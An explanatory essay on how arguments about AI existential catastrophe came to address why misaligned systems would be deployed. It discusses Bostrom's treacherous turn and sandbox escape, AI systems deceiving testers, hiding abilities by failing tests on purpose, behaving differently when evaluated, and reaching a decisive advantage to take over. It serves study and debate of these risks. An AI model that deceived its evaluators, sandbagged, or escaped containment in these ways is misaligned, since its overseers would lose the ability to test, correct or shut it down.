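# How the AI catastrophe argument came to state the deployment step explicitly

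## What the deployment step is and why the argument needs it

For about two decades philosophers and computer scientists have argued that advanced artificial intelligence could cause an existential catastrophe, which the philosopher Toby Ord defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would qualify. So, most of these writers hold, would a future in which people live on but machines keep all the power for good. The argument comes in many versions, and most of them share a skeleton:

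1. It will become possible to build AI systems powerful enough to overpower humanity.
2. It is hard to build such systems so that they pursue what their makers want.
3. Therefore AI will cause a catastrophe.

The conclusion does not follow from the two premises, because people who cannot make a machine safe may decline to use it. Joseph Carlsmith concedes this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a long study written at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. He writes that if nobody could build planes that reliably stay up, we would expect people not to fly, and he adds that such caution becomes more likely as the stakes rise. The difficulty of making AI safe could therefore lead to dangerous systems being widely used or not used at all, and the argument needs a further step to establish which.

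One can make the argument valid by putting more into a premise. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) uses only two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. The second premise covers everything between power and destruction, including anyone's decision to use the systems. The paper then lists four ways humanity might survive: scientific barriers might stop progress, humanity might ban the research, the systems' goals might not lead them to destroy us, or we might reliably detect and disable systems whose goals would. It does not separately list the possibility that people build a system but decide not to use it, which would presumably fall under the fourth. Omitting it is reasonable if one assumes that a finished system will eventually be run somewhere, but that is an assumption about what people will do, and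 it could be false.

### Deployment

In this report, deployment means the point at which an AI system leaves development and testing and gains influence on the real world. This is close to Carlsmith's definition, which also counts influence that runs through people, so a system that only gives advice has real influence if humans act on it. Often there is no single point. OpenAI let a few people use its language model GPT-3 before it opened a wider but still limited service, which it kept under its own control. An organisation may also give a system a little more authority each month without anyone making a decision they would call a launch. Carlsmith uses the term "unintentional deployment" for cases where a system breaks out of its training environment, or gets some other means of influence, before anyone has chosen to release it.

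California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest AI developers, defines deployment more narrowly. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, except when this is mainly for development or evaluation. A company that uses an unreleased model to work on its own code has therefore not deployed it under the law, though it has in the broad sense, since the model is now changing real software on real machines. The law sets separate duties for this kind of internal use. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, large developers must set out their risk assessments before they use a frontier model extensively inside the company, as well as before they release it, and must address the risk that the model gets around their oversight.

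*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), a study of how smaller wars might affect AI safety, uses "deployment" much more narrowly, to mean building AI into critical and widely connected infrastructure such as military command, logistics and intelligence. How plausible it is that no sane developer would deploy a dangerous system depends on which meaning is used. The claim is most plausible for military command and least plausible for internal use, where the model stays inside the company and nobody has to answer to customers or regulators at launch.

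### Misalignment

A system is misaligned if its objectives lead it to act against what its designers and users intend. Incompetence alone does not count. A trading program that loses money because it predicted a share price incorrectly may have the intended objective and simply fail to achieve it. Carlsmith compares misalignment to an employee stealing from the company, and incompetence to an employee giving a bad presentation.

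The fact that companies release imperfect AI all the time does not show that they would release AI liable to seize power, because a system can be misaligned without being dangerous in that way. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a critique of the catastrophe argument, observes that a system that put slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned by most definitions. Nobody would need to fear such a system. Carlsmith likewise sets aside the case of a program that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, wrongly sends electricity to only one of two towns. People may suffer as a result, but the program is not trying to gain or keep power over anyone, and Carlsmith's concern is misaligned power-seeking.

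The definition also leaves unclear whether designers intend their system's power-seeking if they think it quite likely, dislike the prospect, and release the system anyway. Carlsmith counts such behaviour as unintended, though he admits that the choice is not especially principled. The choice is still sensible, because otherwise the definition would exclude the most reckless releases from the discussion.

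### The deployment step

The deployment step is the part of the argument that says misaligned systems will gain real influence, not merely that someone could build them. Thorstad states it similarly in a premise he calls "Misaligned Deployment": humanity will soon develop and deploy a wide range of misaligned artificial agents. He then reviews the reasons believers offer: designers may reward the wrong thing, a system may learn a goal that fits its training but goes wrong elsewhere, and bad goals may be hard to detect. Nearly all of this supports the claim that misaligned agents will be developed, rather than the claim that they will be deployed. The first two reasons explain only how such systems arise. The difficulty of detection helps explain why a developer would release one, but not why a developer who detected the problem would proceed anyway.

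Even if the deployment step holds, the argument is incomplete, because people might notice a deployed system misbehaving and shut it down. Carlsmith examines this possibility separately as "correction", which becomes relevant only once a system has been deployed.

### Unstated, answered or argued

An author can leave a step like this unstated, treat it as an objection and answer it, or argue for it as a premise with reasons of its own. The history of the deployment step consists largely of shifts among these three approaches.

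An argument about AI catastrophe can sometimes leave out the deployment step without being at fault. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) argues that most possible future states of the Earth would kill us, so deploying a "prepotent" system (roughly, one that would transform the planet and that humanity could not stop) without any effort to make it safe would probably do so too. Because this claim covers only what happens if somebody deploys such a system, the paper doesn't need to explain why anybody would. The omission becomes a problem when a reader treats the conditional claim as a forecast.

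A common objection to the AI catastrophe argument is that developers would test a system before deploying it, or that someone would step in. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda et al., 2025) includes this "Checkpoints for Intervention Argument" among the usual grounds for dismissing the danger. To answer it, one need only show that the checkpoints could fail. This keeps catastrophe possible, but a critic can fairly object that it doesn't show how probable catastrophe is.

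An author who argues for the step as a premise must give positive reasons for thinking that dangerous systems will get out, and critics can attack those reasons one at a time. Adding the premise also changes the argument's overall probability. Carlsmith assigns each of his premises a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, then multiplies them. To use invented numbers, if everything else in an argument comes to 40 percent, a deployment step with a 50 percent chance of being true lowers the total to 20 percent. An author who leaves the step unstated in effect gives it a probability of 100 percent, usually without noticing.

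Some texts do not fit neatly into one of these categories. In *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (AI Impacts, 2022), Katja Grace starts with the objection that almost nobody would want to deploy a system that posed a substantial risk of extinction, and sets out to refute it. Her main conclusion is modest, as suits a rebuttal: knowledge of the danger seems unlikely to reliably remove the incentive to deploy. But she also argues that situations in which individuals find the risk worth taking are likely to be common, and there she is defending a premise rather than just answering an objection.

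### Two ways to fill the gap

Explanations of why a misaligned system would end up with real influence, even though its builders don't want a catastrophe, fall into two groups. Some concern what decision-makers believe about the system, and others concern the costs and benefits they weigh. This roughly follows a distinction Carlsmith makes.

On one account, people decide to deploy a system based on misleading evidence, or the system bypasses their decision. It might behave well in tests because it understands what the testers are looking for and expects more freedom afterwards, which is the core of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the treacherous turn. It might also behave well sincerely, then meet situations the tests didn't cover. Or it might never need permission, because it has escaped or gained what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete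 world domination.

Part of this is already happening. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on evaluations, while models are increasingly likely to recognise certain tasks as evaluations and to act differently on them than in ordinary use. There is also no established mechanism for checking, before release, a developer's own judgement that a risk is acceptable. These findings make a passed test less reassuring, but they do not show that any present model is hiding a plan, since a model can react to signs of a test without having a plan.

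On the other account, the decision-makers roughly understand the danger but deploy because they expect to benefit. Grace gives the example of a person who must either deploy the largest model yet or try to call the project off. They believe that models become an existential threat at some scale, and that there is a 1 percent chance the present one is dangerous. Suppose they value the future of humanity at ten times their own career. Their expected loss from deploying is then 0.01 × 10, or a tenth of a career. Calling off the project would do their career far more damage, so they deploy. They are neither stupid nor wicked, but they have ignored the fact that nearly all of the loss would fall on other people, which economists call an externality. If the risks are independent, a hundred such decisions carry a 63 percent chance of at least one disaster. The problem is worse if each person also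 believes that somebody else will deploy anyway, because holding back then seems to achieve nothing.

War may strengthen the incentive. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* argues that prolonged conflict makes delay more damaging and so favours hasty deployment over work on safety, but it leaves open whether such conflicts add pressure beyond what ordinary competition in AI would produce.

Believing that AI is dangerous evidently does not keep people from building it. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online companion to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, quotes Sam Altman, who wrote shortly before co-founding OpenAI that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the probability of extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%".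 These quotations do not show whether that belief would keep people from releasing a particular system they knew to be misaligned, because a founder may think the technology deadly and his own company the safest place for it.

The two accounts combine easily. Carlsmith worries most about a system that proves very useful in testing and seems well behaved. Profit and rivalry would then push people to release it, and the evidence would give them little reason not to.

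Each account points to different remedies. If developers are likely to be deceived, the remedies are better tests, tools for identifying a system's actual goals, and secure containment during training. A conscientious company is then in nearly as much danger as a careless one. If developers are likely to go ahead knowingly, better tests may only give them a more exact estimate of the risk they are taking, and the remedies are legal liability, regulation and agreements between rivals. If a system can escape before anyone decides whether to release it, rules about release come too late. Cappelen and colleagues similarly observe that each of their survival stories supports a different policy.

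### A short timeline

Writers disagree about whether the argument has changed. In 2019, Tom Adamczewski, Ben Garfinkel and Richard Ngo all suggested that the case for AI risk had shifted or drifted over the years. Carlsmith sees some of this in places, but says that for him the basic thrust has stayed much the same.

- 2008: Eliezer Yudkowsky publishes an early statement of the danger.
- 2014: Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* introduces the treacherous turn to a wide readership.
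- 2018 to 2019: The psychologist Steven Pinker, and then Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, publicly reject the idea that intelligent machines would seek power.
- 2019: Amanda Askell and colleagues examine how competition affects developers' investment in safety.
- 2020: Garfinkel argues that gradual progress would let people notice the problem before it became catastrophic. Toby Ord, Ngo, and Critch and Krueger publish their own accounts of the risk.
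- April 2021: Carlsmith devotes a full section of his study to deployment.
- August 2022: AI Impacts publishes Grace's argument from incentives.
- 2025: Yudkowsky and Soares publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In September California enacts SB 53.
- 2026: Cappelen and colleagues publish their two-premise argument in January, and Thorstad his critique in June.

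## Arguments up to 2014: why the decision to release hardly mattered

Early writers on the danger wrote a lot about whether people would build a superintelligence, a machine far better than the best human minds at nearly everything, but much less about whether people would then release it. Burden (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, describes the work before 2014 as mainly about the difficulty of specifying a machine's goals and predicting its behaviour. Many of the problems looked intractable, partly because of how people had defined superintelligence. If the machine can outsmart humanity at every turn, it is hard to see how humanity could win. The same definition makes the decision to release the machine look unimportant, because it could escape any confinement or persuade its guards to let it out.

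### The decision to build

The argument begins with I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good adds that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

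Good weighs the cost of building the machine against its value. He cites an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and suggests valuing the machine at a million times as much, a "megakeynes". He admits that the value might be negative, since the machine might make humanity redundant. He doubts that anyone would spend more than a thousandth of a keynes, or about £100 million, on building it. That is a billionth of a megakeynes, so if the value is positive, even a minute chance of success would justify the spending. The calculation doesn't allow for owners who finish the machine and then leave it switched off. Good opens by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early, so owners would have no motive to leave it off. His proviso that the machine be docile also assumes that it is already running and giving advice.

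Good later changed his mind. James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, quotes a biographical note that Good wrote in 1998 on receiving a computing award. In it, Good suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction", because international competition meant we could not prevent the machines from taking over. He thought we were lemmings. Nobody read the note aloud at the ceremony, and hardly anyone knew of it.

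Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 in the hope of building safe advanced AI, attributed the danger to error. His 2008 chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" observes that people who cause huge catastrophes need not be evil, or even unusually stupid. One of his examples is a neural network meant to spot camouflaged tanks for the US Army. Researchers trained it on 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone, and it then classified 100 held-back photographs without error. In the Pentagon's tests it did no better than chance. The tank photographs had all been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky warns that the story may be apocryphal, but he regards such failures as a serious practical problem.

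A machine trained to make people smile could go wrong in the same way. While it is weak, it can get smiles only by doing things people like. Once it is far more capable than its programmers, it might satisfy its goal more fully by covering the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces. The programmers could miss this even if the machine never deceived them, because they tested it only while it was weak.

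In Yudkowsky's account, nobody has to release the machine. He distinguishes a developmental stage, when the programmers can rewrite the machine without its consent, from a later stage when they cannot. The machine moves from one to the other by becoming more intelligent. He thinks this could happen abruptly, and compares it to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team assembled layer by layer in Chicago in 1942. Progress dies away if each self-improvement leads to an average of 0.9994 further ones, but sustains itself at 1.0006, so a tiny addition by the builders could make the difference. He then describes one path, which he admits is guesswork, by which a machine thinking a million times faster than people might acquire molecular nanotechnology (machinery that can rearrange matter atom by atom) in about a week.

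The chapter does describe a world in which people deliberately hand over power. Human institutions in that world can reliably tell friendly machines from unfriendly ones, and they give the friendly ones revocable power. Yudkowsky considers this an easy case and plans for a harder one, in which the first machine past some threshold determines the outcome for everyone. He also imagines a world where any unfriendly machine could destroy humanity and nobody could stop researchers from building one after another. He writes that we would be doomed in that world, because anyone who keeps dealing from a deck will eventually deal the ace of clubs, but he thinks such a world unlikely. His argument is close to a defence of the deployment step because it infers disaster from the number of people who might act, but the act it considers is building a machine rather than deploying one.

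David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, states the human decision openly but then sets it aside. He turns Good's reasoning into a formal argument with three premises: there will be human-level AI within centuries, AI more intelligent than any human within decades after that, and superintelligence within further decades. He qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from exercising their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a general disinclination to build them, or a government that actively prevents it.

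Chalmers does not count everything that might prevent superintelligence as a defeater, since his argument would then amount only to the claim that superintelligence will arrive unless something stops it. His argument would be wrong, for instance, if human intelligence were close to the highest possible. But a reader who expects humanity to decide against building superintelligence can accept all three premises, because that decision would be a defeater. He thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, but finds it far from obvious that there will be any. When he discussed this at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the US government would not try to prevent such AI, because a foreign power might then create it first.

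This argument concludes only that superintelligence will be created, which is not in itself a catastrophe. Chalmers discusses release later in the paper, when he asks how to keep the machines from doing harm. He proposes developing them in a virtual world and watching how they behave. If they turn out badly, we could leave them in isolation or slow the simulation down. Switching it off may not be an option, because it would be a form of genocide if the systems are conscious. If they turn out well, we could allow limited communication, and later connect them to machinery in our world and let them see their own code.

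This is a real deployment decision, with a trial period and a gradual grant of access, but Chalmers expects it to help only with the early systems. Many of the benefits of a superintelligence depend on giving it access to our world, and the people watching it can grant that access whenever they like. It could tell them how many lives it would save, or work out from human psychology exactly what would persuade them, and so determine what they decide. Chalmers concludes that if it wants to escape, it almost certainly will.

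### Bostrom's argument

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave these ideas their best-known form. John Danaher, a lecturer in law at Galway in Ireland, set out its central argument in numbered steps on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions. In slightly plainer words, it runs:

1. The first superintelligence, because it is first, could obtain a decisive strategic advantage and shape the future of all life that began on Earth. (The first-mover thesis.)
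2. More or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal. (The orthogonality thesis.)
3. Whatever its final goal, a superintelligence is likely to adopt certain intermediate goals that help with almost anything, among them acquiring more and more resources. (The instrumental convergence thesis.)
4. So the first superintelligence may have the power to shape the future, could easily have goals quite unlike ours, and would probably have reason to acquire resources without limit.
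5. Human beings consist of useful resources, and depend on many others to survive.
6. So the first superintelligence could have both the power and the reason to do things that lead to human extinction.

The argument has no step in which anyone releases the machine. The first-mover thesis comes closest, because it explains the machine's power, but it attributes that power to being ahead of everyone else rather than to anyone's permission. The argument also concludes only that the machine *could* do these things, so it hardly needs a premise about human decisions unless it is then used as a forecast.

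Bostrom himself grants, according to Philosophical Disquisitions, that it would seem "incredible" for a project to build and release something so dangerous, since developers would surely test the machine first and give it benevolent goals. To the point about benevolent goals, he replies that nobody knows how to specify a goal safely. Burden recounts Bostrom's example of a machine told to make exactly one million paperclips, which might turn the planet into counting equipment to check its count.

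Both reasons for incredulity assume that developers would not release a machine they knew was dangerous. Bostrom can therefore answer the point about testing by showing only that developers might not know, without addressing whether they would release the machine if they did.

### The sandbox

Bostrom makes the case with a story. In the version in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his book, AI gradually takes over the running of trains, cars, household robots and military vehicles. There are accidents, such as a driverless truck hitting oncoming traffic and a drone firing at civilians. Some people call for regulation and others for smarter systems. The smarter systems make fewer mistakes, and the public draws the natural lesson that the smarter an AI is, the safer it is.

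Some researchers then make progress towards general machine intelligence. They test their "seed AI", an early system that can improve itself, in a closed environment called a sandbox. It behaves well, and its behaviour improves as it becomes more intelligent. After a few adjustments, the results are as good as they could be. The researchers let it out, which dooms humanity.

Anyone who still objected by that point would face many obstacles. Alarmists have predicted disaster before and been wrong every time. Large and growing industries have vested interests in AI, and governments see it as vital to economic competitiveness and military security. Many eminent scientists have built their careers on it. The new system has passed its tests, and researchers, who have worked towards human-level AI for most of a century, are thrilled with it and will not abandon the work just as it is about to succeed.

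Bostrom's story already contains, in outline, most of what later authors would say about incentives. These pressures make the release easier to believe, but it happens because the researchers have been fooled. If the laboratory were a small charity whose staff had no careers or money at stake, they would still see the excellent results and would probably still open the sandbox. If the industries and careers were at stake, but testing revealed that the system would kill everyone if it got out, it is not clear that anybody would release it. Bostrom does call the outcome "preordained" because so much has been invested, which suggests that he thinks they might release it even then. But he gives no argument that investment would outweigh a failed test, and in the story the researchers release the system because it did well in testing.

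In what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, a machine that has become strong enough strikes without warning and begins to reshape the world according to its own values. He warns against considering only machines that cooperate so that people will release them. A machine might accept its own destruction if it expected the programmers to build a successor with similar goals. It might even break down in a reassuring way, so that the engineers who examined the remains thought they had learned something and trusted the next system more.

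In another version, the machine is sincere at first. Its goal is to make its sponsor happy, so it gives useful answers, makes money and shows a delightful personality, because those are the only methods it has. It then becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better, and only then does it have anything to hide. Yudkowsky's example of the smiling faces makes the same point. The researchers' tests were accurate when they ran them, but would mislead them about the machine's later behaviour even if it had been perfectly sincere.

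### Why one release is enough

A mistaken release need not be a disaster if it can be reversed, as when a car maker recalls cars with faulty brakes. The treacherous turn explains how a dangerous machine might get out, but not why people could not then shut it down. Bostrom's explanation for that is the decisive strategic advantage.

If the machine already has a decisive advantage when it turns against people, Bostrom writes, any attempt to stop it will fail. If it does not, it may hide its intentions until it does. Either way, people discover their mistake too late to correct it, because the machine chooses when to turn. A deceptive machine with no prospect of dominance might do a lot of damage, but it could then be switched off, and its makers would learn from the mistake. When a single machine can dominate, other people's caution doesn't help, because even if ninety-nine laboratories kept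 their systems locked up, the hundredth would still determine everyone's future.

Such an advantage could also make permission unnecessary. Much of the argument therefore depends on whether one system could get so far ahead. Critics later objected that this requires a sudden jump in capability.

### What a passed test is worth

Suppose a laboratory thinks its new system has a 50 percent chance of being misaligned, and it has a test that aligned systems always pass. If misaligned systems always pass too, the chance remains 50 percent after a pass. If they pass only 20 percent of the time, then among 100 such systems, 50 aligned ones and 10 misaligned ones will pass. A system that passes therefore has a 10 in 60 chance, or about 17 percent, of being misaligned.

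More tests help only if they catch misaligned systems that earlier tests missed. If a second test were independent of the first, only 2 of the 10 misaligned systems would pass it, and the chance that a system passing both was misaligned would fall to about 4 percent. But if those 10 passed because they recognised that they were being tested, they will probably pass the next test too, and the chance will stay near 17 percent however often the laboratory repeats the test. A pass can even raise the chance of misalignment. If aligned systems make honest mistakes and pass only 80 percent of the time, while deceptive ones always pass, a pass raises it from 50 to 56 percent.

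None of this justifies starting at 50 percent. A laboratory that started at 1 percent and used a test that every machine passes would stay at 1 percent. The treacherous turn prevents good behaviour from lowering the estimate, but a high estimate needs a separate justification. The orthogonality thesis is not enough, because it is only the claim that a highly intelligent machine could have terrible goals, not that it probably would. The justification has to come mainly from the difficulty of specifying goals.

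Another gap matters more for the deployment step. A laboratory that had done these sums would know that the danger was still 50 percent after a faultless test, and a sane one would keep the system in the sandbox. The story ends as it does only if the researchers overestimate what the test shows. Bostrom gives them a reason to do so, which is the long record of smarter systems being safer. In a passage quoted in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (Danaher, 2015), he also writes that one should not be too confident that no credible project could overlook something so obvious.

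The argument therefore does depend on an assumption about human decisions, which is that developers will overlook or underestimate the possibility of deception. This assumption was more plausible for developers who had not read Bostrom's book. If developers read and understand the book but release the system anyway, their motives must come from the industries, careers and national rivalries that Bostrom mentions but does not use in his argument.

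### If no test can reassure us

Danaher objects that if we take the treacherous turn seriously, no amount of good behaviour could show that a machine is safe. He compares Bostrom to the sceptical theists, philosophers who defend belief in God against the problem of evil. Some suffering, such as that of a deer dying unseen in a forest fire, appears to serve no purpose. Critics of religion infer that it probably serves none, and that a good and all-powerful God therefore probably does not exist. Sceptical theists reply that human minds are too limited to draw that inference. Bostrom likewise denies that a machine's seeming benevolent shows that it is, and he too appeals to a mind that sees much further than ours.

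Anyone who truly accepts the theists' reply, that any suffering may serve a hidden good, has no confident reason to help a bleeding child they find tied to a tree. Danaher thinks the treacherous turn similarly leads to a suspicion of AI that could become paralysing. Bostrom allows that a machine might conceal its abilities as well as its aims, underreporting its progress and deliberately failing the harder tests. If so, Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing program Watson might already be superintelligent and waiting for a chance to act.

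Danaher sees two possible responses. We might treat the result as absurd and conclude that something is wrong with the idea that led to it. On this view, Bostrom has merely applied David Hume's doubt about whether the sun will rise tomorrow to computers, and we should go on testing carefully as engineers always have. Or we might accept the result, in which case we should be more frightened than Bostrom is, shut down all AI research and hope that no existing system has already turned against us. Danaher leans slightly towards the more alarming conclusion in one respect, because God is supposed to have made everything, so everything is some evidence of God's intentions, whereas we see very little of a machine in a box.

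I think one can do better than either — but only by limiting the claim.

Hume's doubt applies to every regularity in nature, including the sunrise, which happens whether or not anyone is watching. The treacherous turn concerns only the behaviour of something that understands it is being tested and benefits from passing. People discount such evidence all the time. An employer learns little about an applicant's temper from an interview, and so asks former colleagues. With a machine, the equivalent might be how it behaved before it could understand its testers, how it behaves when it cannot tell that a test is under way, or what researchers find when they examine its internal workings. Such evidence is useful even if it is inconclusive, as long as it turns out well more often for aligned systems than for misaligned ones, like the test that misaligned systems pass 20 percent of the time. Watson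 is no longer a puzzle either, since we know enough about how it works to doubt that it could plan a deception.

In passages that Danaher quotes, Bostrom warns that a clever enough machine would realise that its programmers might be inspecting its code and would adjust its thinking accordingly. But he allows that the programmers might catch it in the brief moment after it first conceives of deceiving people and before it hides the thought. Developers have many chances to catch that moment if capabilities grow slowly, but may have none if they grow over a weekend. Danaher's objection is therefore serious for a superintelligence that is fully formed when testing begins, but much weaker for systems that researchers have observed throughout their development.

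### Language models and the story

After reading Bostrom's book, Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI forecasting, used to repeat its argument to others. He later claimed that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, do not fit it. In his view, they are general AIs that actually do what we want, rather than pretending to until they have a decisive strategic advantage. He thinks this difference critically affects the argument's conclusion.

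Good behaviour alone cannot establish Barnett's point, because Bostrom's machine also behaves well while it is weak. Barnett needs a reason to think the models are not pretending. The most promising one is that they became generally useful before they could sustain a secret plan. Their behaviour would then be reliable evidence that ordinary training can produce roughly what people want. That is a reason to start from a figure lower than 50 percent, but it is weaker evidence about what more capable successors will do.

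The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that models increasingly act differently when they recognise an evaluation, which makes it harder to be as confident as Barnett was. If behaving better during evaluations raised the pass rate of misaligned systems from 20 to 80 percent, a system that passed would have a 44 percent chance of being misaligned instead of 17 percent.

Yet the finding does not quite match Bostrom's story either. His machine would behave well in ordinary use too until it was strong enough to win, because misbehaving anywhere would expose it. If a model behaves well in tests and worse outside them, developers can discover the problem by comparing the two. The researchers in the story could not make that comparison because their machine had never left its sandbox.

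## Racing and voluntary release in the work of 2013 to 2020

In Bostrom's sandbox story, researchers release their machine because they misread its tests. A paper he co-wrote a year before publishing the story describes developers who know how much risk they are taking but accept it because a rival might otherwise finish first. By 2020, this paper and a few others had collected most of the reasons people might release a dangerous system, but they presented those reasons as models, lists and classifications rather than as a premise of the main argument.

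### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Safety can change a score by at most 1, so when µ is large, capability affects who wins more than reducing safety does.

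A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The paper leaves aside teams hostile enough to prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

The model then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose that all teams have chosen the same safety *s*, and one of them considers lowering its own by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* to it and a rival's win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se* and the expected gain is ε*se*/µ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has made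 a disaster more likely by ε, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = µ/(*en*). If this value is more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.

The paper also covers teams that know only their own capability, and teams that know everyone's. The probability of disaster is:

- with no information, 1 − µ/(*en*) if µ is below *en*, and otherwise 0;
- with private information, 1 − *n*µ/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)) if µ is below *en* − *e* + 1, and otherwise (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/((*n* + 1)µⁿ);
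- with public information, 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) if µ is below *e*. If µ is higher, one must add (µ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)µⁿ).

With µ = 1, the formulas give these risks:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = ½ | 5 teams, *e* = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

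Less enmity always lowers the risk. Adding teams usually raises it, but lowers it when teams have private information and µ is large. At µ = 5 and *e* = ½, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent, because only weak teams skimp on safety and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

Surprisingly, information raises the risk of disaster. Two moderately hostile teams take no risk if neither knows any team's capability, including its own, but if each learns its own capability, the chance of disaster is 56 percent. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is ½. The leader can then choose a safety level of 0.4 and still win. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to drop its own safety below 0.2, which would make winning worth less than 0.2. Letting the leader win is worth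 half of 0.4, or 0.2, so the runner-up does not try. With a lead of only 0.02, the leader's safety level falls to 0.04. Armstrong and colleagues thought that real teams in 2013 were close to the case of no information, since nobody knew how hard AI would be. Laboratories that publish benchmark scores for each new model have since moved towards public information.

The paper lists several ways its model simplifies reality. In practice, teams might know their rivals' capabilities only vaguely, feel more hostile towards some rivals than others, or be unsure how safe their own system is. They might also reach the equilibrium gradually, each cutting safety a little in response to the others. Two further assumptions matter more for the deployment step.

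One assumption of the race model is that a team can always make its system completely safe if it is willing to fall behind. All the danger therefore comes from the teams' choices, and good intentions would be enough to prevent it. They are not enough in Bostrom's sandbox story, where the researchers cannot tell that their machine is dangerous. The race model helps explain why somebody might knowingly accept a danger, but it does not address whether safe systems are hard to build.

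The model also assumes that the winner's AI takes effect as soon as it exists, so no team ever has a finished system that it could decide not to use. Adding that decision would change little if a rival were about to finish an equally safe system. Among five ignorant teams with µ = 1 and *e* = ½, the winner has a safety level of 0.4, so using its AI is worth 0.4 to it, while letting an equally reckless rival use its own is worth 0.2. But the model contains no outcome in which nobody uses such an AI. If the teams could agree not to use one, and each valued the world as it is at 0.5, all of them would prefer to wait. Whether a race leads to deployment thus depends partly on whether the teams believe that waiting is possible.

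### The race in *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains a version of this model on page 247, in a box headed "A risk-race to the bottom." The box is part of the book's discussion of strategy, which comes after its case for expecting a catastrophe. The chapter that asks whether doom is the default outcome begins on page 115.

*Superintelligence 28*, a guide written for an online reading group, summarises Bostrom's argument. If several projects are close to success and the first will gain a great deal, all of them may sacrifice safety to improve their chances. Bostrom proposes collaboration, which should bring more safety, slower progress, less damage from conflict and a fairer division of the benefits. He thinks it should start early, while nobody knows who stands to gain most, although few people at that stage think the project important enough to bother. He also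 proposes a "common good principle" that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity.

The guide quotes objections from Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, who doubted that safety and capability can be separated as neatly in practice as in the model. Customers might reward careful companies, many researchers seemed to care about safety, and systems that work closely with people might need to be safe to be useful at all. If so, a company could compete by being safer. This is a good objection to treating every precaution as a handicap, but it works best for faults that customers can see. A system that served them well for years before turning on them would sell just as well as a safe one. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, has since argued that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish competitor.

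Bostrom's preface shows that his main argument depended little on racing or voluntary release. "Once unfriendly superintelligence exists," he writes, "it would prevent us from replacing it." The argument requires only that the machine exist, so it makes no difference whether a race, a mistake or an escape let it out. In the later chapter, a race makes a bad outcome more likely by leaving less time for safety, but it does not explain why an unsafe machine would be released.

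### Escape and voluntary release

Kaj Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, a chapter from 2018, distinguishes between an AI escaping from its creators and being released by them. In a summary, *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), Sotala describes the usual story, in which a research group develops artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's), which becomes superintelligent, escapes from its creators and takes over the world. Critics had objected that such a specific story needs many things to go wrong in turn. Sotala agrees, but replies that each stage has alternatives. In particular, an AI might not have to escape, because its creators might release it.

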